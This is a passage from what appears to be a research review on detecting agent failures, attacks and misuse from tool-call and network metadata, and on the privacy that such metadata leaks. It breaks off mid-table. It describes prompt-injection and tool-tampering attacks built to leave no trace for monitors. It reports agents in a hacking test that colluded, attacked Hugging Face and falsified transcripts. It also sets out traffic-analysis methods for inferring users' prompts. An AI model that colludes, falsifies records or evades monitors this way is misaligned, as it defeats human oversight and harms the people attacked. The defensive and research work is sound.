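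Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the score of the best content-blind rule from a method's accuracy. They chose from three rules, which name the first, middle or last step. They then applied this correction to published results on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. It has 126 runs from automatically generated systems and 58 from systems that people designed by hand. This table shows six of the ten results:

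| System | Type of runs | Accuracy | Content-blind rule | Difference (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Generated | 51.6% | 15.9% | +36 |
| AgenTracer-8B | Generated | 42.9% | 15.9% | +27 |
| Best original method | Generated | 25.4% | 15.9% | +10 |
| CHIEF | Hand-designed | 29.3% | 12.1% | +17 |
| RAFFLES | Hand-designed | 27.6% | 12.1% | +16 |
| Best original method | Hand-designed | 8.6% | 12.1% | −3 |

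Six of the ten results were still clearly better than the rule, including both RAFFLES results. The best method from the original Who&When paper was not clearly better on either type of run. The comparison also depends on the choice of content-blind rule. For example, always naming the second step was right for 26.0% of the generated runs, slightly more than the best original method.

Subtracting a content-blind score doesn't correct wrong labels. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels by restarting a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs. They restarted it about 331 times per run and measured how often it succeeded from each point. If the agent succeeds in 24 of 32 attempts from just before a step but only 4 of 32 from just after it, that step probably caused the failure.

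Four language models read the runs and named the first mistake in each, but only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step where the agent's chance of success dropped most. Shen and colleagues tested 95 labelled steps, and the chance didn't drop at 64 of them. It also didn't drop at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had labelled. A detector could agree perfectly with such labels and still direct an operator to the wrong step.

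All 47 runs eventually reached a point from which the agent would almost certainly fail, whereas most SILENT-Bench failures had no decisive step. The results differ partly because Shen and colleagues measured whether this particular agent would recover, while Naagarajan and Streif asked whether anyone could still reach the goal. When Naagarajan and Streif applied their own test to 198 coding failures, only 7.6% had a step after which the correct repair no longer worked. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks that their agent solved only some of the time, because the chance of success can't fall during a task the agent never solves.

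### Training only on successful runs

Several detectors learn only from successful or normal runs, so they don't need confirmed failures for training. Pathak and colleagues tested one called SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs and flags anything outside it. Its accuracy was 96.5% on the stock-market runs and 89.6% on the writing runs. Despite the 89.6% accuracy, the reported precision and recall imply that SVDD wrongly flagged 12 of the 49 normal writing runs. The overlap between labels and features also affects these results.

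Naagarajan and Streif used successful runs both to define normal behaviour and to set the alarm threshold. On 165 runs, an equally weighted combination of internal activations, tool errors and text similarity reached an AUROC of 0.859. Using labelled failures to adjust the weights raised it only to 0.862. With activations alone, the score hardly changed when they reduced the number of successful runs from 21 to 5. They didn't repeat this test with step counts or tool order, so the result doesn't show how many runs a metadata monitor would need.

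Even a few successful runs can be hard to collect. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in only 3 of 50 airline runs, too few for a reliable baseline. The baseline may also include failures mistaken for successes. When failures made up 30% of it, the AUROC for activations stayed at about 0.85, but the AUROC for text similarity fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents OAT, a system trained on about 100 successful runs that looks for the steps contributing to a failure. OAT learns how a model's internal representations normally change during a run and flags steps that depart from this pattern. On new runs of the same kind, its AUROC for finding faulty steps was 0.629, compared with 0.589 for Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, and 0.515 for GPT-5.

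On Who&When, OAT flagged three steps per run, and the labelled step was among them 45% of the time. The random baseline was right 14% of the time with one guess per run, and three random guesses could reach up to 41%. OAT's AUROC of 0.758 is stronger evidence. The labelled steps tend to come early, but ranking steps by position alone, earliest first, would give an AUROC of about 0.60, based on the average positions that Naagarajan and Streif report. Yeh and colleagues therefore seem to have found information beyond position, but they needed the model's internal representations to find it.

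These detectors also raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector caught 63% of failures when allowed to flag 10% of good runs. If 1% of runs failed, only 6% of its alarms would be real. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs people review first. A reviewer would read about 17 flagged runs to find one failure, compared with about 100 runs chosen at random.

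## Can metadata reveal an attack or misuse?

Most failures are accidental, but in an attack someone wants the agent to do harm. The attacker may plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read (a prompt injection), or may control one of the agent's tools. In misuse, the user makes the harmful request, such as asking the agent to write malware.

Whether metadata reveals an attack or misuse depends largely on how the harm changes the run. A structural attack changes which tool calls the agent makes, or their order, while a content-only attack changes the arguments or results of calls the agent would have made anyway. The same distinction applies to misuse, since probing a stranger's server takes unusual actions but writing malware takes the same actions as writing any other program.

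### Four attacks on the invoice run

Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the file that the agent reads in the invoice run, or has taken control of its test tool. This table compares four possible attacks with the original run:

| Attack | Type | Difference in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| The agent also reads the customer list and emails it to a stranger | Structural | Two more tool calls |
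| The agent emails Evan, who works for a competitor, instead of Dana | Content-only | None |
| The agent sets the tax rate to 0.27 instead of 0.21 | Content-only | None |
| The test tool returns its usual report for passing tests, although three tests failed | Content-only | None |

Evan's name has four letters, like Dana's, so the input to the email tool is still 75 bytes long. The wrong tax rate has as many digits as the right one, and the false test report is the usual 1,150 bytes. The tools, their order and their status codes also stay the same, and the durations differ no more than they would between two normal runs.

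Two runs with the same record get the same score, so a detector that uses only this metadata cannot flag the email to Evan without also flagging the email to Dana.

Many content-only attacks leave some trace in the metadata. A longer email address would change the byte count, and a false result can lead the agent to make different calls afterwards. Experiments are needed to determine how much a monitor can learn from such side effects.

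### The same detector with and without content

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained one type of detector on metadata and then on content. The data were 605 normal runs and 3,797 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks that involve calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. The attacker changed both the arguments and the results of tool calls in 82% of the attacked runs, only the results in 11%, and only the arguments in 7%.

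The detector represents each run as a graph whose points are tool calls. It links consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from the earlier call's result reappears in the later call's arguments. GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs, combines each call's features with those of its neighbours and then scores the whole run.

The metadata version represented each call by the tool's name, the length of the result and a hash of the arguments. The content version instead used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and results.

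Zavrak trained the detector on 70% of the tasks and tested it on another 20% that it had never seen. The AUROC was 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. The metadata score is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three repetitions, but the gap between the two scores is more than twice that.

Even with content, the detector caught only 77% of the attacks while flagging 11% of normal runs. Zavrak broke down recall by type of attack for one of the repetitions. It was 87% when the attacker had changed both arguments and results, 82% for results alone and 37% for arguments alone. An attack on the arguments might replace one research paper's identifier with another's. Both identifiers are valid, and the detector's input doesn't include the user's request, so it can't detect that the paper is the wrong one.

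The graph itself contributed little, since XGBoost, the decision-tree method from the previous section, reached 0.975 using embeddings pooled over each run, without any links between calls. Zavrak doesn't report a test of XGBoost on metadata, so even these three features might allow a score above 0.640. Even with content, the best score on ATBench, a second benchmark with short runs and subtler attacks, was only 0.784.

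### How a detector can memorise tasks

When Zavrak split the runs at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898. Zavrak attributes this to the detector learning which tools belong to which task instead of what an attack looks like.

A detector can get a high AUROC by recognizing the task instead of the attack. Suppose there are 100 attacked runs and 100 normal ones. A calendar task accounts for 90 of the attacked runs and 10 of the normal ones, and a file task accounts for the rest. The detector gives every calendar run a high score and every file run a low one, without using any evidence of an attack. If you pair each attacked run with each normal run, it ranks 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs correctly and 100 wrongly, and ties on 1,800. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. On a new task, the same detector would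 do no better than chance.

A detector can also benefit legitimately from having seen a task before. If it has learned that a particular calendar lookup normally returns 200 bytes, a 600-byte result is evidence of tampering. A company whose agent repeats the same few tasks could use this, if it had examples of attacks on those tasks to train the detector on. Zavrak's experiment doesn't separate this effect from the one in the invented example, so it's unclear how close to 0.898 such a company could get.

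The size of the increase is also uncertain, because Zavrak attributes the 0.640 to GraphSAGE in one table and to GAT, a different graph neural network, in another. The content score also rose when training and testing shared tasks, but only from 0.891 to 0.992 with GAT.

### Is metadata really insufficient?

Zavrak compared the full range of models only on content, so the experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that structural metadata is insufficient "regardless of architecture", meaning whichever type of model the detector uses. The other metadata-only result comes from a version of GAT that first trained on normal runs without labels. It scored 0.510, about the same as guessing.

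The three features also leave out much of what a metadata log contains, including durations, error codes and argument sizes. The detector summarised each run by the averages and maximums of its calls' features, so it had no direct record of the number of calls. If a false result made an agent retry a tool five times, the detector would have had little chance of detecting the retries.

The graph also didn't record which of two linked calls came first, so reading the customer list and then sending an email looked the same as sending an email and then reading the list. Only in the first case could the email contain the list. The detectors described earlier in this report rely on the order of calls.

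Other design choices could have made the metadata score too high. The graph's links between results and later arguments come from comparing their text, so building it required content. The hash of the arguments also depends on content, although this single number probably helped very little.

All the attacked runs came from one model, glm-4-flash, while the normal runs came from eight, so a detector could score well just by recognising glm-4-flash. Zavrak checked whether metadata made this possible by training a classifier to pick out that model's normal runs. Its AUROC was 0.41, no better than guessing. The check didn't cover content, and models can have recognisable writing styles, so the gap between 0.640 and 0.917 may partly reflect how well the content version recognised the model.

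Whether metadata can reveal an attack depends mostly on the type of attack. Most of RAS-Eval's attacks are content-only, meaning they falsify arguments and results without changing which tools the agent calls. Zavrak's result is good evidence that tool names and result lengths reveal little about such attacks on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't measure how well metadata reveals structural attacks.

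### What network traffic reveals about misuse

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested both structural and content-only misuse. They recorded the network traffic of 3,114 runs by Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with various models. They then tested whether thirteen existing traffic classifiers could identify the malicious runs, mainly from the sizes, directions and times of packets. They hid the network addresses so that the classifiers couldn't use them to recognise the services involved.

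The runs covered 20 tasks, three of them malicious. In one, the agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable online shop. In another, it wrote programs that carry out known attack techniques. In the third, it tried to escape the restrictions of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The 17 harmless tasks included fixing software, answering questions and booking trains.

All 13 classifiers had an accuracy above 90%, but the test set contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. A classifier that never raised an alarm would have been right 90.4% of the time. This table shows how that compares with seven of the classifiers, using counts worked out from the reported rates:

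| Classifier | Malicious runs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| YaTC and NetMamba | 5 each | 0 | 92.8% |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer | 6 each | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

Seven of the 13 classifiers caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the attacks on the online shop but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape the sandbox. Their overall recall of 25% or 30% therefore mostly reflects how many of the 20 malicious runs were attacks on the shop.

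This difference fits the distinction between structural and content-only harm. An agent that attacks a website changes the traffic by scanning pages and sending many unusual requests. An agent that writes malware exchanges text with its model and runs programs, as any coding agent does. A log of tool calls might not help, since it would show file edits and test runs for both malware and ordinary code.

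Some classifiers nevertheless did fairly well on all three malicious tasks. The most accurate, Tik-Tok, made four errors in 209 runs. Li and colleagues suggest that malicious coding runs may differ from ordinary ones in their repeated attempts to bypass security, their calls to the model and their changes of strategy. If so, metadata can reveal some misuse even when each action looks normal.

A less encouraging explanation is that the classifiers may have learned to recognise three particular tasks, as Zavrak's detector apparently did. Li and colleagues divided the runs of each task at random between training and testing, so the classifiers had already seen all three malicious tasks. The same problems may also appear in both sets, because the 3,114 runs cover only 659 distinct problems, an average of almost five runs each. To find out, Li and colleagues would have to train a classifier without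 one of the malicious tasks and then test it on that task.

The test included only 20 malicious runs, so Deep Fingerprinting's recall of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Deep Fingerprinting uses only the directions of packets and Tik-Tok adds their times, but the two differed by just one error, so the experiment doesn't show that timing helps. Almost one in ten test runs was malicious, a far higher share than most companies would see, and false alarms matter more when attacks are rare.

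### Recognising the type of work

A company might allow an agent to fix code but not to operate its booking system. Li and colleagues' second experiment is relevant to detecting this kind of misuse because its classifiers had to sort runs into five types of work. Their accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 72.7%, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common type, so the traffic contained useful information about the type of work.

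The classifiers often confused answering general questions with assessing scientific evidence. Across all 13, they labeled 35% of the evidence runs as general questions and 23% of the general runs as evidence assessment. In both types of work, the agent searches for sources, reads them and writes an answer. A company that allowed one and prohibited the other would get many false alarms.

The connection to the model was more informative than the agent's other connections. When Li and colleagues retrained eight classifiers on only the traffic to and from the model, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. It fell by 4.3 points when they used only the remaining traffic. An observer can therefore learn about the type of work even if the agent's tools never use the network. This is useful for monitoring but also a risk to users' privacy.

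Identifying individual actions was harder. Li and colleagues divided each run into steps and used a language model to label them from the agent's logs. They grouped the labels into 47 types of action, such as searching, writing code and testing for a known security flaw. Eight classifiers identified the correct type for 35.5% to 46.2% of steps. Always answering "search" would have been correct for 25% of steps.

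Even these results depended on the agent's logs, which Li and colleagues used to determine where each step began. Someone watching only the network would have to infer this from the packets.

The average is also a poor measure of how well the classifiers recognize attacks, because they did best on common actions. The ten most common types made up 72% of the steps but at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers. Most steps that would matter to a security team were rare. The test set included 527 searches but only eight attempts to probe a sandbox, five attempts to exploit a flaw and two attempts to bypass a restriction. Attempts to insert commands into a database query were an exception, with 50. Monitoring with the agent's own trace requires less inference, because the trace includes the name of each tool.

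### When an attack looks like ordinary work

Even a structural attack can be hard to recognise if legitimate work has a similar structure. Del Rosario tried to train a language model to find attacks in OpenTelemetry traces in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). In one example, an agent queries a database, another compresses the data and a third uploads it to an outside server. Each step is common in normal work, so a monitor has to judge the sequence as a whole.

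Del Rosario started with a security model of eight billion parameters and trained it further on 80,851 examples. These included 35,026 artificial traces written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then had to label 30 new traces as benign, suspicious or malicious:

| Correct answer | Labelled malicious | Labelled suspicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

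The model called 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious, which gives the reported false positive rate of 66.7%. If an operator also investigated the traces it called suspicious, the rate would be 100%, because the model cleared no traces. Recall would also be 100%, but flagging every trace would achieve the same result. Investigating only the traces labeled "malicious" doesn't help, since the model applied that label to more benign traces than malicious ones.

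Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which he estimates focused on attacks. Almost a quarter of the examples came from collections on helpfulness and factual accuracy, so his estimate is too high for the whole training set, though it may be more accurate for the traces. A model that sees few harmless sequences can learn to treat any sequence of several steps as an attack.

The model's mistakes fit this explanation. It flagged a routine that queried a database, generated a PDF and emailed a report, and gave "data exfiltration" as the reason. The routine resembles a theft because both collect data, package it and send it away. They differ in who receives the data and whether anyone asked for it to be sent.

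Del Rosario's traces contained some of that information, because they included tool parameters such as file paths and recipients. Yet when an agent read a system's password file and sent it to a site called attacker.com, the model labelled the trace only as suspicious. Missing content alone can't explain this poor result, although a monitor restricted to metadata would have had less information.

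Del Rosario then rewrote the prompt to explain that most business workflows are harmless and added two worked examples, but the scores didn't change. He concludes that prompting cannot correct a bias from training. One alternative prompt and 30 traces are too little evidence for such a general claim, and he hasn't yet tested his proposed remedy of training on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces. The experiment shows how badly a detector can perform when it has too few examples of normal work, but not whether a better-trained detector could recognise attacks from the order of actions.

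### Actions that should never occur

Metadata is most useful when a rule prohibits an action completely, because a monitor then doesn't need to judge whether the action looks normal. For example, a company that prohibits unapproved agents could look for a program that looks up the address of a language-model service and then starts a command shell. Canale and Soulis suggest searching for this sequence in the continuous event logs that Windows security tools can record, which would catch short-lived agents that an hourly scan misses. Approved agents produce the same sequence, so the company would also need a list of them to avoid false alarms.

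Connections between agents can also reveal an attack or misuse. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) points out that an observer can often see which agents communicate even when they encrypt every message, because the network needs addresses to deliver them. If the operator has prohibited all contact between certain agents, a single connection between them shows that something is wrong.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. They should have sent none, so a monitor that counted connections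 between agents could have raised an alarm more than two days before the attack began on 11 July. The counts alone wouldn't have revealed what the agents were planning. The monitor would also have needed a source of data the agents couldn't alter, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Even then, staff have to act on an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

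## How much private information does the metadata give away?

Metadata can reveal private information even when nobody reads users' prompts. Advocates of mass surveillance have defended collecting telephone and email records by arguing that metadata is less invasive than content. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* describes this "appeal to metadata" as at least partly flawed, because machine learning can infer sensitive content from patterns and because people use the word "metadata" loosely. Both objections also apply to metadata from agents. For instance, Claude Code's default log can include the user's email address and the name of a project folder.

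### What telephone and location records revealed

In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) tested how much telephone records disclose. They collected records of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages from 823 volunteers. The records showed the telephone numbers, the times and the lengths of calls, but not what anyone said or wrote. The researchers could easily find out who many of the numbers belonged to. From patterns of calls, they inferred that one person was having a relapse of multiple sclerosis, another had an irregular heartbeat and another was having an abortion.

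Mayer and colleagues describe their dataset as small and unrepresentative, and they had little independent information to check their inferences against. The study therefore shows that telephone records can reveal an illness, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

Removing names from a log may not help either. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. Each entry gave the hour of a call or message and the antenna that handled it. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. To put a name to a record, someone would still need to know four places where that person had been and when, but they could learn this from a colleague or a social media account.

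A log of agent runs has the same weakness. Suppose each of 1,000 employees starts 20 runs at random minutes of an eight-hour day. The chance that a particular employee started a run in each of four given minutes is (20/480)⁴, or about 3 in a million. Anyone who remembers four times when a colleague used the agent could almost certainly find that colleague's record and read the rest of it. (People's habits overlap more than this assumes, so in practice it might take a few more times.)

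### An illness in a list of tool names

Tool names can be as revealing as telephone numbers, and nobody has to look them up. This invented log comes from a personal assistant agent and contains no arguments or results:

| Date | Time | Tools called, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 02:10 | symptom_search, symptom_search, find_specialist |
| 4 March | 08:05 | book_appointment, add_calendar_event |
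| 11 March | 16:40 | order_prescription, insurance_claim |
| 8 April | 16:45 | order_prescription, insurance_claim |
| 6 May | 16:30 | order_prescription, insurance_claim |

The user worried about a symptom at night, saw a specialist and now orders medicine every 28 days, which suggests a long-term condition. The log doesn't include the disease's name, and the patient could be the user's child. But an insurer or employer might act on the suspicion without proof.

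Metadata can also reveal a job search. Suppose an employee's agent calls search_jobs during several lunch breaks, then edit_document and submit_application. If a week later it adds a calendar event for a morning when it is otherwise idle, a manager can guess that the employee has a job interview.

How much such a log discloses depends on its labels. If the software recorded every outside tool as "mcp_tool", as Claude Code does by default, the calls that revealed the illness and the job search would look the same as any other call to an outside tool. The 28-day interval would still be there, but it would be hard to notice among everything else the agent did.

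### What encryption leaves visible

Someone who can't read the log can still learn about a run through traffic analysis, which means watching the network. Encryption hides the text of a message but not its length, because the usual methods add only a fixed number of bytes.

Many services stream a model's reply, sending each token as soon as the model writes it. Suppose a model writes "Take one tablet daily." as the tokens "Take", " one", " tablet", " daily" and ".", and each packet has 90 extra bytes. The packets are then 94, 94, 97, 96 and 91 bytes long. An observer who subtracts 90 gets token lengths of 4, 4, 7, 6 and 1. Some services send the whole reply so far with every new token, so the observer subtracts each packet's size from the next instead.

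Many sentences have the same word lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) gives the example "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. There are nearly 800,000 ways to complete it.

The researchers narrowed down the possibilities by training language models to translate lengths into text. One model predicts the first sentence of a reply, and a second predicts each later sentence, using the previous prediction as context. For instance, a reply that began with how to apply a cream for an itch might continue with how often to apply it. The training data also included sample replies from the assistant under attack, because assistants have recognisable styles and reuse phrases.

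Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to accurately reconstruct 29% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 55%. The attack recovers only the reply, but a reply often makes the question obvious. Of the 16 products they examined, 11, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude, exposed token lengths, and another three possibly did.

The attack works only if the observer can work out the length of each token. A provider can prevent this by sending several tokens together or by adding text of random length to every message, as Cloudflare did after the researchers reported the problem.

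### Whisper Leak

An observer may be able to identify a conversation's topic without recovering the exact words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to engage in money laundering?", and put each one to 28 models about 100 times. For comparison, they asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on 20 unseen versions of the question.

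The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The text gives this threshold as 98%, but the results table shows only 12 models clearly above that. Packet sizes were usually more informative than times. For Mistral Large, a classifier using only sizes scored 100%, and the best one using only times scored 64%.

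McDonald and Bar Or also estimate how many conversations about money laundering an observer could find if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. For 17 models, they report that the observer could find 5% to 20% of these conversations with 100% precision.

This estimate is much less certain than it looks. The figures in the paper's results table imply that each test used only about 2,340 unrelated questions, and a precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarm on any of them. A single false alarm would have reduced the estimated precision to 4.5% at 20% recall, and to 1.2% at 5% recall. Zero false alarms in 2,340 questions is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.13%, which would give a precision of only 1.5% at 20% recall. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative interpretation.

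The test also covered only one topic, and most of the 100 questions have nearly the same answer. The classifiers may have learned to recognize a model explaining that money laundering is illegal. They might do worse on a broader topic such as health, where answers vary much more.

### Do the countermeasures work?

McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before the providers responded. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied.

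OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed message. McDonald and Bar Or tested this and two other defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was easy to attack and the defences helped it relatively little:

| Defence | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of random length in each message | Real traffic from Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% |
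| Five tokens in each message | Simulation | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets at random intervals | Simulation | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Even small reductions like these matter a lot when the topic is rare. Five models without these fixes scored between about 90% and 93%, but at a recall of 10% their estimated precision was at most 2.3%, so nearly every alarm would have been false. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack on padded traffic is unlikely to be a practical risk with current techniques, though they expect better attacks.

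That assessment dates from 2025 and covers one topic. It doesn't establish how well the fixes work in 2026, or whether they protect agents, whose traffic has more structure than a single reply. In 2026 experiments using packet data alone, Li and colleagues correctly identified commercial agents' type of work more often than guessing would, which suggests that these agents still reveal some information.

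### What the choice of agent says about its user

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tried to identify which agent a person was using. An image-generation agent first sends some text, pauses, then delivers a large file. A literature-search agent may make a quick request and follow it with a long summary. Padding each token does little to hide differences this large.

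Researchers studied GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. They wrote 150 prompts for each of 50 popular GPTs and recorded the resulting network traffic. Their system, AgentPrint, divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. They trained a neural network on this data.

AgentPrint's average F1 score was 0.866 when traffic to other websites was included, and 0.824 with only the traffic to and from ChatGPT. The browser produced the other traffic when it loaded outside material or when the simulated user followed a link. Some GPTs regularly send their users to particular sites, which makes them easy to recognise.

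The choice of GPTs and prompts probably made the task easier. Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs that used no special tools, wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function, and discarded short text-only replies. Someone who asks a diagram-drawing agent an ordinary question would produce less distinctive traffic.

Once an observer knows which agent someone uses, its purpose may reveal something about that person. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the names and descriptions of 12,432 GPTs and judge what their use would suggest about a user:

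| Attribute | GPTs that suggest a specific value | GPTs that suggest a broader group | Share of all GPTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 3,184 | 6,817 | 80% |
| Ethnicity or nationality | 586 | 1,610 | 18% |
| Health | 110 | 346 | 3.7% |
| Religion | 159 | 113 | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 25 | 85 | 0.9% |

These are a model's judgments about descriptions, and nobody checked them against actual users. The small shares are still a concern, because an observer interested in religion could ignore most GPTs and watch for the 272 that suggest a user's religion.

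Zhang and colleagues then tried to infer occupations from the agents people use. They asked 49 people to pick the GPTs they would probably use at work and to rank their top five. AgentPrint's three best guesses included the right type of occupation for 69.1% of them. But 33 of the 49 people were managers, technologists or clerical and service workers, so always naming those three groups would have been right for 67.3%. The first guess is better evidence. It was right for 46.3%, compared with 26.5% for always guessing "manager". (The method didn't know how common each occupation was, which makes this comparison a little harsh.)

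The result was stronger for 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful. The three guesses included the right answer for 73.9% of these users, compared with 51.7% for always naming the three most common groups. But one language model had selected the agents each simulated worker would use, and another had classified which work activities each agent could help with. The accuracy could partly reflect similarities in how the two models link occupations to activities.

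The researchers simulated mistakes in identifying the 49 people's agents without recording those people's traffic, so the experiment doesn't show that an observer could work out a real person's occupation from the network.

### One benchmark, three kinds of inference

The September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues tests inferences about the model, the type of prompt and the task of a group of agents. The abstract gives higher figures than the detailed results:

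| What the classifier had to identify | Abstract | Detailed results | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 models | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| One of 6 types of prompt | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| One of 10 types of task done by a group of agents | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% or 86.0%, depending on how the agents communicate | 10% |

The detailed results are safer to use, because the paper describes how the researchers obtained them and doesn't explain the higher figures.

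The type of prompt is the most sensitive of these for an individual user. The six types included summaries, code, mathematics and requests for harmful content. Some were easy to tell apart by the length of the request, since a typical request for a summary took up 1,388 bytes and a mathematical question only 78. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore used only the replies, which gave the 67.4%. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, both of which tend to produce answers with several steps.

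The ten types of task for groups of agents included clinical reasoning and contract analysis, so an observer could learn from the traffic that a hospital or law firm was using agents for confidential work. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could still identify the task 66.5% or 78.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 54.0% or 58.7% when the researchers removed every feature based on sizes or amounts of data, so the timing and order of messages still revealed a lot.

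Some of this accuracy may come from differences between benchmarks, since many of the ten task types came from different existing ones. The size of the agents' outgoing messages was the most informative feature, and each benchmark may have its own style and length of prompt. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained it on groups of agents that communicated directly and tested it on groups with a central planner, or the reverse.

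### From the laboratory to a real network

All these experiments gave the observer advantages that would be hard to get in practice, including a short list of possible answers. When Zhang and colleagues added GPTs from outside AgentPrint's list, its score fell only from 0.866 to 0.848, but those GPTs supplied just 428 of the 7,739 recordings, or about 6%. OpenAI's users had created more than 755,000 GPTs by October 2024, and the 50 on AgentPrint's list appear to have accounted for less than a third of all conversations. On a real network, most GPT traffic would therefore come from agents the classifier was not trained on.

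The number of recordings can also be misleading. The 60,000 conversations in Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark come from only 60 prompts, each sent 100 times to each of ten models. This repetition captures variation in the replies but not in users' questions. Testing the classifiers on prompts they hadn't seen was fair, but 60 prompts represent a tiny part of what people ask.

Pouryousef and colleagues' own server also sent each piece of text as a separate message, without the padding that some commercial services now use. For the groups of agents, they recorded the traffic inside the machine, so it never crossed a real network, where packets can be delayed or lost.

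Finally, the researchers assumed that the observer knew where each run began and ended. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a person used one agent at a time and that its traffic was separate from other browsing, though a laptop may have dozens of connections open at once. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent's traffic can also pass through a relay with an innocuous name, so an observer might not recognise it as AI traffic.

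An observer who can watch the same household for years, as an internet provider could, has some advantages that the experiments left out. McDonald and Bar Or found that their classifiers improved with more training data, and they note that several suspicious conversations from one person are stronger evidence than a single conversation.

The four difficulties also disappear for anyone who can read the agent's own log, which separates the runs, names the tools and often gives the user's email address. The network experiments are therefore a poor guide to the privacy risk from an employer, a monitoring vendor or a thief who copies the log, because all of them would have better information than these classifiers were given.

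### The same features serve the monitor and the eavesdropper

The features that let a monitor tell one kind of run from another also let an observer infer what the user is doing. If long gaps and large downloads distinguish research from programming, a company can use them to check that its coding agent is only writing code, but a competitor could also use them to find out that the company has started a research project. Li and colleagues' ANT audited agents with the same kind of classifier that others have used to spy on agents' users.

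A company that also stores the prompts can learn little more from the metadata. The danger is that it will treat the metadata as harmless, keep it longer than the prompts, and send it to outside vendors who would never have received them.

A monitor may need less detail than an eavesdropper uses. Identifying which of ten equally common tasks an agent is doing takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. An alarm that goes off in 1% of runs conveys only 0.08 bits per run on average. The people who receive the alarm don't need the detailed records that the program may need to compute it.

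Some monitors can also work with very little metadata. A monitor can detect that an agent is stuck in a loop from repeated identical calls, without data on whether the agent is searching for jobs or symptoms. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, the best measure of a run's shape was the number of steps, which is one figure per run, whereas AgentPrint used 7,200. But even simple totals reveal something. In Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark, two measures of a reply's volume were enough to identify the type of prompt 37% of the time, about twice as often as guessing.

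This reply works better for failures than for misuse. Suppose a company forbids employees from using its agent to apply for other jobs. To enforce that rule, a monitor must recognise job searches, so the company learns from every correct alarm which employee wants to leave.

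## How can the metadata be protected, and what must be kept?

A company can make a metadata log less revealing by storing less detail or by letting fewer people see it. Most protections of this kind also take away something that a detector uses:

| Protection | What it hides | What it weakens most |
|---|---|---|
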